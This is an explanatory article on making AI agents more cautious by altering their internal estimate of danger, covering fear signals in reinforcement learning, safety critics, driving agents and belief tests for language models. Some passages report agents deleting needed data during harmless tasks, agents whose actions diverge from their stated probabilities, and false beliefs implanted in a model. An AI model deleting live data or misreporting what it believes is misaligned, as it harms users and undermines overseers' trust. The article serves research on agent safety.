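# Steering an agent by changing its internal estimate of danger

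## Where an agent's estimate of danger sits and how it can be changed

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Agents often act with incomplete information about how dangerous their situation is. A walking robot cannot confirm that the floor ahead is dry, and a software agent told to free up disk space may have no information about whether someone still needs the files. Developers can make an agent more careful by restricting what it may do, or by changing its estimate of the danger and letting it choose its own actions.

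A hazard here is any state or event that would cause harm or failure, such as a collision, a fall or an irreversible mistake. The hazard estimate is the agent's internal representation of how likely, near or bad a hazard is. It may be a single number or a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. A belief-level intervention changes the hazard estimate but not the set of permitted actions. The word "belief" doesn't imply consciousness, and the difference between an agent's beliefs and its goals matters for safety whatever one thinks about machine minds. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose goal is harmless, but which will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

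### The parts of an agent

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Engineers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, a reward function scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. A low value estimate can mean that a bad outcome is likely or that it is very bad, and the number alone does not show which. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next, often separately for each action the agent is considering.

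Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Researchers can find a direction for harm by running the network on examples with and without harm and comparing the activations. A probe reads the concept by measuring how far an activation lies along this direction. Activation steering adds a vector in this direction to the activations while the network runs, without retraining it. A direction that works for probing may not work for steering. Levine notes that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and that only an intervention can show that the network uses what the probe detects. Steering towards one concept can also affect related ones, although in chat models the directions for harm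 and refusal are at least partly separate.

### Three routes to caution

Suppose a company asks a software agent to retire three old database tables. In one case out of ten, a nightly job still depends on the tables, and deleting them destroys prices that exist nowhere else. Nothing in the request indicates this. The agent can delete the tables at once or spend some effort checking first. This example comes from SafeTask, a set of 1,295 simulated office tasks that Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built in *TAP* to study harm that agents cause while carrying out harmless requests.

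The most direct remedy is an action constraint, a rule or filter that blocks, replaces or penalises particular actions whatever the agent believes. For example, a filter could refuse any deletion not preceded by a check. It would work in the one dangerous case but require extra effort in the nine safe ones, and it would cover only the actions its designer had thought of.

The other two routes leave the choice open and change what goes into it. Let p be the probability that the tables are in use, D the reward that the agent loses if it deletes them anyway, and the premium the cost of checking. A risk-neutral agent cares only about averages. Acting at once costs it pD on average, so it will pay at most pD for the check. A risk-averse agent gives large losses more than their proportional weight. Under exponential utility, the version that Dong and colleagues use, the dissatisfaction with a loss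 x grows as e^(kx), where k is the coefficient of risk aversion. Acting at once then has an average dissatisfaction of 1 − p + p·e^(kD), and paying a premium m for certain has a dissatisfaction of e^(km). Setting the two equal gives the highest premium the agent will accept:

m = (1/k) · log(1 − p + p·e^(kD))

With p = 0.1, D = 1.5 and k = 2, the risk-neutral limit is 0.15 and the risk-averse limit is about 0.53. If the check costs 0.3, the risk-neutral agent deletes without checking and the risk-averse agent checks first, even though both estimate the probability of danger at 0.1.

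Changing the risk-neutral agent's belief can produce the same check. If the agent believes the probability is about 0.36, its limit becomes 0.36 × 1.5, again about 0.53. Its attitude to loss is unchanged, but it now expects the loss more often than the loss occurs.

Changing how much an agent minds a loss is harder in practice than the algebra suggests. Dong and colleagues found that the obvious method, a larger penalty, does little under GRPO, a common training method for language models. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt relative to the average and spread of its group. A larger penalty also widens the spread, which nearly cancels the penalty's effect on the score. In a group of 16 attempts with one disaster, the disaster's relative score approaches about −3.9 however severe the penalty becomes. The penalty has no effect in groups without a disaster,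 where training still rewards the agent for skipping the check.

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, caused harm in 91.6% of the SafeTask episodes that contained a hazard. Training on average reward raised this to 99.7%, an eightfold penalty gave 94.3%, and a training constraint on the overall rate of harm gave 99.1%. A risk-averse objective, which concentrates each update on the worst attempts, lowered the rate to 66.5%, which is still high. On a second model, OLMo-3-7B, the same objective gave 81.6%, slightly worse than the 80.0% from a plain instruction to check before changing or deleting data. None of these methods was designed to change the model's estimate of how likely a hazard is. Even the instruction only specifies what to do and contains no information about the danger.

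### Where the estimate can be changed

An engineer who wants to move the believed p from 0.1 to 0.36 has several places to do it, depending on how the agent works:

- In the training signal. A fear signal, an internal quantity that rises as a hazard is predicted, can influence what the agent learns. The term implies no feeling.
- In a separate risk estimate. Some agents have a safety critic, a network that learns to predict the chance of future failure from a state and an action. If the policy takes that number as an input, one can simply raise it.
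- In the perceived scene. A robot's map can contain an obstacle that is not there.
- In the predicted future. A world action model is a robot policy that generates a prediction of future images or states together with its actions, and an engineer can replace the prediction with a worse one.
- In text. A language model can read a warning that one deletion in three destroys live data.
- In the hidden activations, by steering along a direction for harm or fear.

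We can be more certain of what a change did in some of these places than in others. Raising an explicit risk number leaves little doubt about what changed. The effect of a training signal is less clear, because the same penalty can teach an agent that a hazard is common or that it is severe. Steering is the hardest to interpret. A fear vector might raise the estimate of danger or the aversion to it. It might also shift only the decision criterion, which is how much evidence a system requires before it reports a hazard. Or it might disturb the network as any intervention of that size would, so careful experiments include a matched control, an intervention of equal size in a random or unrelated direction.

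### Why one choice cannot settle what changed

At D = 1.5, the agent with the inflated belief and the agent with the strong aversion to loss behave identically, but their behavior diverges when the stakes change. The table shows the highest premium each would pay.

| Loss D | Risk-neutral, believes 0.1 | Risk-neutral, believes 0.36 | Risk-averse (k = 2), believes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
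| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 1.86 |

For a small loss, the agent with the inflated belief pays more than twice what the risk-averse agent would. For a large loss it pays too little, and large losses are where caution matters most. No single false probability fixes this, because to match the risk-averse agent the believed p would have to be 0.16 at the lowest stake, 0.36 at the middle one and 0.62 at the highest. It would then rise with the size of the loss, so it would no longer be an estimate of how likely the loss is.

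Insurance economists have run into the same problem in human data. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of households that face a 5% chance of losing 10,000. Their demand for full insurance can be explained equally well by strong risk aversion, or by milder risk aversion combined with giving the loss a weight of 10% instead of 5%. If every policy had to carry a deductible of 2,500, the first explanation would predict more demand than the second, so a regulator who relied on the wrong one would forecast demand incorrectly.

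Several choices are therefore more informative than one, but it matters which choices they are. Varying D cannot distinguish an agent that puts the probability that the tables are in use at 0.36 from one that puts it at 0.1 but counts every loss at 3.6 times its size, since probability times perceived loss is the same for both at any stake. A side bet that pays a fixed prize if the tables turn out to be in use can distinguish them, because the first agent will value the bet at 36% of the prize and the second at 10%.

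Even side bets cannot always reveal what an agent believes. Suppose an agent believes 0.1 but gives everything that happens in the dangerous world, prizes included, about five times the weight. It will always make the same choices as the agent that believes 0.36. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) states that if the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world, even a complete record of preferences does not determine the belief. Levine makes a corresponding distinction for artificial agents. An observer who knows what the agent wants can infer its model of the world from the points at which it switches from one action to another. If both the goal and the model are unknown, many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

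The weight a person gives an outcome need not reflect a belief about its probability. People who have just been told that an event has a 3% chance sometimes act as though it had a 7% chance, even though they know the odds. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) shows that a person's choices can distinguish this habit, called probability weighting, from a false belief when there are two possible losses, but not when there is only one. In the standard model of probability weighting, the weight on each loss depends on which loss is larger, whereas the weights that come from false beliefs do not. In the paper's simulation of 5,000 insurance buyers, the deductibles that a buyer chose for the two losses were almost uncorrelated under false beliefs (0.05) and strongly correlated under probability weighting (0.70).

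### What would show that a belief changed

If an intervention has changed what the agent believes, its answers, forecasts and choices across different tasks should change together. For example, if an attempt to raise the database agent's p to 0.36 has worked, the agent should put the chance that the tables are in use near 36% and predict that about 36 of the next hundred checks will find a problem. The premiums it accepts and the bets it takes should imply the same probability at every stake. An agent that only minds the loss more, or is only under a filter, will still forecast ten problems in a hundred. The filtered agent will also delete the tables as soon as the filter is removed.

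New evidence can also help test whether an intervention changed the agent's beliefs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) relies on the idea that new information changes an agent's beliefs but not its tastes. A belief-level intervention should do the same, and new information should be able to override it. If a reliable check finds that no job uses the tables, the extra caution should disappear.

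The test presupposes that a language model has something steady enough to count as a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examined this with 16 differently worded prompts on each of 500 cases, drawn from medical screening, a game of hidden roles and the forecasting of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others posed the same decision as a threshold, a pair of error costs or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses ranked the others correctly 80–95% of the time, against 50% by chance. One direct question about the probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and often demanded a higher probability before acting when the decision took the form of a bet. A stated probability is therefore a fairly good measure of belief in strong models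 but a poor one in weak models. The study did not test whether an artificially raised belief is as consistent.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. If an agent acts on the probability it states, its action should give no further information about the truth, and a higher stated probability should shift its choices towards the actions that suit it. An experimenter can test both conditions without knowing what the model values. On four medical diagnosis tasks with four models, every pairing of task and model failed the first condition. For the stronger models the failure was small. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5%, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The second condition mostly held, with one clear violation among the 16 pairings. Meeting both conditions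 would not prove that an agent is sincere, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport consistently.

A model can also use a belief consistently across tasks but give it up when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a language model, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When they implanted the false temperature with a persuasive prompt, the model used it to write code for an oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. Beliefs implanted by training on synthetic documents mostly survived the argument, except where they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

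The opposite failure is an accurate estimate that the agent doesn't act on. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. To measure such lapses over 3,194 decisions, they estimated the model's belief about its position from its activations and its preferences from its past moves, then calculated how much value it lost whenever it didn't choose the best action under that belief. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, even though its position became harder to read from the activations. Both figures are rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning. The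 researchers got stronger evidence by intervening on the model. Its action changed to match reasoning text transplanted from another decision, but changed much less when they edited activations from which a probe could easily read the relevant facts.

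## Fear signals learned during reinforcement learning

Most work on artificial fear began by changing the training signal to fix a specific fault. Some agents learn to avoid a disaster, then forget about it and run into it again.

### How an agent forgets its disasters

The fault appears in deep Q-networks, or DQNs, a kind of agent best known for learning to play Atari video games. For each state s and action a, a DQN learns a value estimate, Q(s, a), and it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves that estimate towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus the best estimate available in the next state s′. Leaving out the discount that shrinks distant rewards, the target is

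y = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′.

The network trains on a store of past experience, usually the most recent part. Early in training, the agent has many disasters, which fill the store, and it learns to avoid them. New, uneventful experience then pushes the disasters out. Because the same network weights serve every state, training on safe states gradually overwrites what the network had learned about dangerous ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) compares the result to a self-driving car that has to run over a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them. A bigger penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the store along with the disaster.

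Adventure Seeker is a very simple game designed to show the problem. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and at each step moves left or right by a small, slightly random amount. The reward at each step is the player's height, and walking past either edge is fatal. The correct policy is to climb and turn back near the top. A DQN learns this quickly, but with further training it starts always moving right and goes over the edge.

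### Intrinsic fear

The remedy, which Lipton and colleagues first proposed in 2016, is a second network that learns to recognise the approach of a disaster. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that episode into a safe store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The second network, the fear model, trains on batches drawn half from each store, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety, so its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1. The training procedure then subtracts this output, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the DQN's target:

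y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger store can keep all of them, so the fear model keeps learning from them long after they have left the DQN's own store. The designer only has to supply a way to recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but its training method inflates the estimate. Half of the training examples are dangerous, so a state that is equally common in the dangerous and safe stores scores about 0.5, even if only one state in a hundred comes shortly before a disaster. The DQN also receives only the product λF, so, as with any value estimate, it is impossible to tell from its trained values whether the DQN treats disasters as likely or as severe.

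A penalty on dangerous places could reduce the agent's reward if the best policy has to pass through them. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. With a penalty weight of λ, that policy would lose at most λε per step to the fear penalty. The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well when the penalty is counted, so its average reward in the original task is at most λε below the optimum. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, the same 1% allows a loss of 0.4, and 2.5% allows a loss of 1, which is the full range of the reward. The result limits only the loss of reward and doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes.

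A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. If the model trains on N examples, the reward lost through its mistakes has an upper bound roughly proportional to λ(V + log(1/δ))/N, where V measures how flexible the classifier is and 1 − δ is the confidence with which the bound holds. This assumes that the examples come from the states the agent will visit. An appendix drops this assumption, which adds a term to the bound for how much the states the agent visits change between updates. A fear model trained on one policy's accidents can therefore be wrong about the states the next policy visits.

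In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs, while plain DQNs kept falling. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and it did no better than the plain DQN. This is evidence that the danger zone matters as well as the memory of past catastrophes.

Results also depended on the fear radius, which sets how far ahead the fear reaches. In Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, agents with a short radius sometimes survived for millions of steps and sometimes kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. The researchers settled on a radius of 20.

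The results were more mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear signal led to more reward and fewer deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the plain DQN got no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the DQN with the fear signal learned quickly. But in Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fear signal raised the reward and left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which the points outweighed the deaths. If so, the fear signal had not made it more careful in any useful sense.

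Intrinsic fear affects the policy only through the Q-values learned in training. Once training ends, the DQN chooses actions by comparing its Q-values, without using the fear model F, so an engineer could delete F or multiply its output by ten without changing a single action. If training continued without F, the penalty would fade from the targets and the agent could start forgetting dangerous states again. Making the finished agent more cautious would require more training with a larger penalty weight λ. By contrast, a policy that takes a safety critic's output as an input can respond immediately when that output is changed.

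### Fear learned from examples of danger

An agent with intrinsic fear still has to experience catastrophes to learn from them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by warning the agent with a small set of examples. They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated world where the agent sees only what is in front of it and must reach an object without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that it made a mistake.

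They recorded 38 short sequences that approach the danger in three moves and 38 that don't. A network with an external memory learned to distinguish the two sets. During training, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and estimates the probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous approach. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. The agent learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each episode lasts at most 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

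| Training signal | Episode length (steps) | Fear reward per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of a single image | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of a sequence, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of a sequence, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of a sequence, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

The second row comes from an earlier design that reacts to single images instead of sequences. Its penalty for fear of death never quite fell to zero, so the agent was penalized for as long as it stayed alive, and it learned to end the episode by dying as soon as possible. A fear signal must fall to zero in some states, or it stops distinguishing danger from safety.

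Lowering the threshold allows a weaker resemblance to danger to trigger the penalty, without changing the memory network's probability. Sanchez and colleagues expected this to produce excessive avoidance, which they compare to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may learn to treat irrelevant features of a situation as signs of danger. They describe the low-threshold agent as so averse to risk that it keeps away from the frightening area and finds the goal less often.

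The results only partly support this. Both lower thresholds gave longer episodes than PPO alone, which suggests that the signal deterred the agent from the street. But the middle threshold gave the longest episodes, which the researchers attribute to the low-threshold agent reaching the goal and so finishing early. That is hard to reconcile with an agent too anxious to reach the goal. Episode length is also a poor measure of safety, since an agent that stands still lasts the full 150 steps. Above all, none of the agents learned the task. The highest task reward in any configuration was 0.08, while a method that started from a known optimal policy averaged 0.77.

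As with intrinsic fear, the policy receives no fear value when it acts, so changing the threshold after training would have no effect until the agent trained again.

### Driving agents that forecast their own danger

Researchers on self-driving cars have moved the fear signal closer to the point where the agent chooses an action. Much of this work starts from FNI-RL, which He, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*. They modelled it on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in defensive reactions. A summary from NTU (2024), the Singapore university where they developed it, describes the fear as a combination of anticipated harm and uncertainty. The agent learns to earn reward while keeping its accumulated fear within a limit, and a second, adversarial agent tries to maximize that fear. He, Wu and colleagues report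 that the agent committed fewer safety violations than the baseline agents and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers. According to NTU, it avoided collisions better than the humans when another vehicle suddenly cut in.

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that FNI-RL computes fear from the current state without accounting for what the next action will cause. Two junctions can look alike even though the neighbouring car is about to turn in only one of them. If fear depends only on the present state, subtracting it lowers the value of braking and of accelerating by the same amount, so it can affect the choice between them only through the states that follow. Intrinsic fear partly avoids this problem because it penalises the next state, which depends on the action.

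Brain-SAD calculates fear from imagined futures. Before acting, the car draws a tentative action from its policy. Several networks then predict the next few steps, including the chance of a collision and how uncertain the predicted state is. The fear signal is the weighted average

fear = β × predicted collision risk + (1 − β) × predicted uncertainty

with β between 0 and 1. When fear is low, the car uses a long-term policy, which compares candidate actions and favours those with high expected reward and low fear. When fear is high, it uses an emergency policy, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest one inside a safe range. The range depends on how hard the most threatening neighbour requires the car to brake. This second part is an action constraint, although fear decides when it applies.

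Rong and colleagues tested the system in a traffic simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. At the busiest junction, 97.1% of episodes ended without a collision, compared with 93.5% for FNI-RL. The average reward was 94.2 versus 92.9, and the car finished in 28.1 seconds versus 30.9. At a simpler junction, the collision-free rate was 97.6%, compared with 96.7% for FNI-RL, and the average reward was 94.4 versus 89.2.

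The car with the learned fear signal drove close to other vehicles. At the busiest junction, its median time to collision (the time until impact if the vehicles kept their current speeds) was 1.10 seconds, compared with 1.57 for the method with the widest margin. Rong and colleagues call its driving somewhat aggressive. A car that forecasts danger well can use the forecast to pass closer to other vehicles, so an accurate fear signal doesn't necessarily make a car visibly cautious.

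The researchers also tested versions with parts removed. At the simpler junction, the long-term policy alone avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes, or 93.6% without its fear cost. The emergency policy alone avoided them in 93.3%, or 82.0% without its safe range of actions, so removing the safe range caused the larger loss. These figures come from full training runs and don't measure how a trained car would act if its fear signal suddenly changed. Because the car recalculates its fear before every action, the design suggests that raising the signal would bring in the emergency policy more often, and lowering it would leave the long-term policy in control closer to a crash.

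### Keeping average fear under a bound

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use almost the same formula for fear but for a different purpose. Their system, SAGE, computes fear as a weighted sum of the predicted probability of a safety violation and a measure of the world model's uncertainty. With weights of 0.5 each, a 30% chance of a violation and an uncertainty of 0.3 give a fear of 0.3, and so do a 10% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5. Because the signal also rises with uncertainty, it isn't strictly an estimate of how likely harm is.

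Training maximises reward on the condition that average fear stays at or below a limit F₀. The procedure gives fear a weight λ and prefers actions with a high value of Q − λF. If average fear is above the limit, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. If it is below the limit, λ falls. The engineer does not have to choose a penalty by hand, but the result depends on the calibration of the fear estimate. If an engineer raised every estimate by the same amount during training, and no way of driving could then bring the average within the limit, λ would keep rising until avoiding fear outweighed making progress.

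SAGE also hands control to an expert when fear passes a threshold, and the car later imitates what the expert did. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold falls when the world model has recently made large prediction errors, which Hu and colleagues call curiosity, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar surroundings. The idea of balancing fear and curiosity comes from "Feariosity", an earlier navigation method by Hu, Mo and colleagues.

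The main experiment used 500 short scenes from recorded traffic, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers also generated adversarial versions in which other vehicles drive more dangerously, for example by cutting in sharply. The table gives the results on the test scenes. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning methods without a fear signal.

| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic | Speed, adversarial traffic (m/s) |
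|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.38 |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 8.52 |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.07 |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.94 |

In adversarial traffic, SAGE had less than a third as many collisions as SAC and drove only about 5% slower. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to fear, because SAGE also learned from an expert's rescues, which the other three methods lacked. Its training also gives every safety violation a fixed value so low that no reward can make an unsafe course look better than a safe one. This changes the severity assigned to harm, not its likelihood. The comparison with FNI-RL also bears on the earlier dispute. Rong and colleagues may be too harsh in describing FNI-RL as a fixed reading of the state, since Hu and colleagues describe it as learning a predictive safety signal.

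Tests on a small wheeled robot show more clearly what the expert contributes. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses. HG-DAgger, which also learns from an expert's corrections but has no fear signal, succeeded in 70, and SAC in 47. On one course, an obstacle repeatedly crossed the robot's path. The expert responded by stopping abruptly, but after repeated fine-tuning the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle.

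After training, the driving policy can work without the expert. In four adversarial scenes where the car had needed rescuing, it later braked or changed lanes in time by itself. The policy doesn't take the fear value as an input, so it would keep its learned caution if the signal were removed. Raising the signal on the road would make the car call on the expert more often but would not make its own driving gentler, at least until the policy's next update. Hu and colleagues warn that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes can distort the signal, so the expert may step in too late or for no reason.

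### A separate fear system with an adjustable weight

All the designs so far combine fear with reward, at least during training. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied an arrangement closer to the one in animals. Psychologists call a fear Pavlovian when a cue that has come before harm triggers an automatic reaction, such as pulling back the hand. The brain appears to learn such fears separately from the results of its actions. This separation may be useful because later rewards cannot cancel the memory of harm.

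Their model has two learners. The instrumental learner estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian learner estimates only the punishment to expect in each state and uses it to favour withdrawal. The agent combines them as

preference for an action = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × Pavlovian bias

where ω is the weight of fear. In the fixed version ω never changes. In the flexible version it follows a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, so fear has a strong influence while the world is surprising and a weaker one once the agent can predict it.

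Mahajan and colleagues compared the versions in a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. They measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 episodes and efficiency by the number of steps to the goal. Among the fixed weights, a moderate 0.5 gave the least pain but took more steps. With a weight of 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. It lost track of the goal and, because each episode continued until it got there, wandered around and collected more pain. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with a weight of 0.5 and considerably faster. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than zero because one move in ten went astray and some uncertainty always remained.

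Fixed fear reduced the reward agents earned in a maze with two goals. One goal is worth 0.1 and is easy to reach. The other is worth 1, but even the safest path to it involves at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting for distance, the larger goal is slightly better, and an agent without Pavlovian fear chose the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, agents chose the small reward more often. They also learned less about the value of the large one because they seldom went near it. In a third maze, with three routes that differed in painfulness, pain decreased as the weight rose to about 0.7 but could increase again above that.

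Here the agent uses fear when it chooses an action. Setting ω to zero after training would remove the bias from the next choice, and raising it would make the agent withdraw more. Some effects would outlast the change, since an agent that has long avoided a place still has poor estimates of what is there. Changing ω alters how much the predicted pain influences the choice, but the Pavlovian learner still predicts the same amount of pain. To change the estimate of danger itself, an engineer would have to alter the predicted punishment.

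The researchers also looked for flexible fear in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers decided whether to touch a jellyfish or pull back, and a wrong choice could bring a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the shock at first came 50% of the time whatever the person did. In the second half of the experiment, the correct choice avoided it 80% of the time. Direct measures of behaviour showed no significant effect, but a comparison of fitted models favoured flexible over fixed fear for both choices and reaction times. The evidence is modest, because uncertainty only ever decreased during the task and other changes over time could produce similar results. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that a single learner with a stronger dislike of punishment might behave similarly.

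### Two sources of excessive avoidance

The simulations suggest that excessive avoidance can come from a fear that was useful at first but was never reduced. People can behave this way too. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, participants gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. The avoidance weakened over the task but was still strong at the end, after 324 trials in which nothing bad had happened. Participants avoided the cue less when the rewards were larger.

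A different explanation puts the fault in what the agent believes about its own future behaviour. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe a variant of Q-learning in which the value of the next state mixes the best and worst available actions:

V(s′) = (1 − β) × max Q(s′, a) + β × min Q(s′, a)

In this formula, β is the agent's degree of pessimism. An ordinary Q-learner has β = 0 and assumes that it will always choose the best action later. Suppose an agent is on a path to a cliff, where falling gives a reward of −1 and the agent can leave safely at any step for a reward of 0. With β = 0, every point on the path has a value of 0, because the agent expects to leave in time. With β = 0.5, the last point before the cliff has a value of −0.5, the one before it −0.25 and the one before that −0.125. With β = 0.9, the values are −0.9, −0.81 and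 −0.73, so the fear weakens only slightly with each step away from the cliff. The agent correctly estimates how bad the fall is and where the cliff lies, but it expects to fail to turn back.

The two faults need different repairs. If fear has too much weight, lowering the weight restores normal behaviour. If the agent is pessimistic about its own control, it needs to learn that it can still escape later. For an artificial agent, that means changing β, because the formula keeps mixing in the worst action no matter how often the agent escapes.

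## Risk estimates that a policy reads, and what happens when they are raised

Most fear signals shape an agent during training and play no part in its later choices. Some agents, however, use a risk estimate every time they act, so raising the estimate might make them more careful immediately. The effect depends on how the agent uses the estimate. A program may use it only to reject dangerous actions, or the policy may take it as an input alongside what the agent sees.

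### A critic that overestimates failure

Early in training, a safety critic has been trained on few failures, and if it underestimates the chance of another, a robot can destroy itself. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate this chance. Their method, CSC, needs only a signal that equals 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, without a map of the dangers or a safe backup controller.

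An ordinary critic learns by reducing its prediction error. CSC minimises a loss with an extra term:

α × (average risk of recorded actions − average risk of the policy's current choices) + ½ × squared prediction error

Here "risk" is the critic's own estimate and α sets the strength of the bias. The extra term pushes the estimate up for actions that the policy now favours and down for actions in the store of past experience. For a single decision with no later consequences, the estimate that minimises this loss differs from the observed failure rate by

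α × (π(a)/μ(a) − 1)

where π(a) is how often the current policy picks action a, and μ(a) is how often that action appears in the store. Suppose α is 0.5, the store contains two actions equally often, and the policy now picks the first one 60% of the time. The critic overrates the risk of the first action by 0.1 and underrates the second by 0.1. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate is 0.02 too high. So the overestimate holds on average for what the agent currently wants to do, but not for every action. If the policy behaves exactly as it did in the past, the bias vanishes, which makes it a form of pessimism towards novelty.

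Before each move, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

The designer chooses χ, the permitted failure rate. The discount factor γ sets how much later events count. In the experiments, γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, so the threshold is 0.0003 after a run of episodes without failures. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass. The agent therefore draws at most 100 candidates, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

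This rejection step makes CSC a hybrid, because the inflated estimate is a changed belief that the program uses as an action constraint. The estimate also acts as a penalty while the policy trains, much like a fear signal, but the policy network never receives it as an input.

Adding the same amount to every estimate would affect these two uses differently. The training penalty depends on how risky an action is compared with the policy's average action in the same state, so a uniform increase cancels out. In the rejection step, fewer actions would pass. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a very large α would leave no acceptable action and the agent would search forever, so they stop the search after 100 candidates. Once no candidate passes, only their ranking matters, so raising all the estimates further by the same amount has no effect.

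The researchers also prove a limit on failures. After each policy update, with high probability,

chance of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε measures how much the new policy can change the risk in any one state. A larger overestimate lowers the bound. The experiments used a δ of 0.01. With that value and ε at its maximum of 2, the bound keeps failures below χ only when Δ exceeds 28, but Δ cannot exceed 2 because it compares differences between probabilities. The theorem shows why overestimation helps, but it put no useful limit on failures in these experiments unless ε was far below its maximum.

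The practical results were better than the theorem guaranteed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher reward. Some failures still occurred with χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first.

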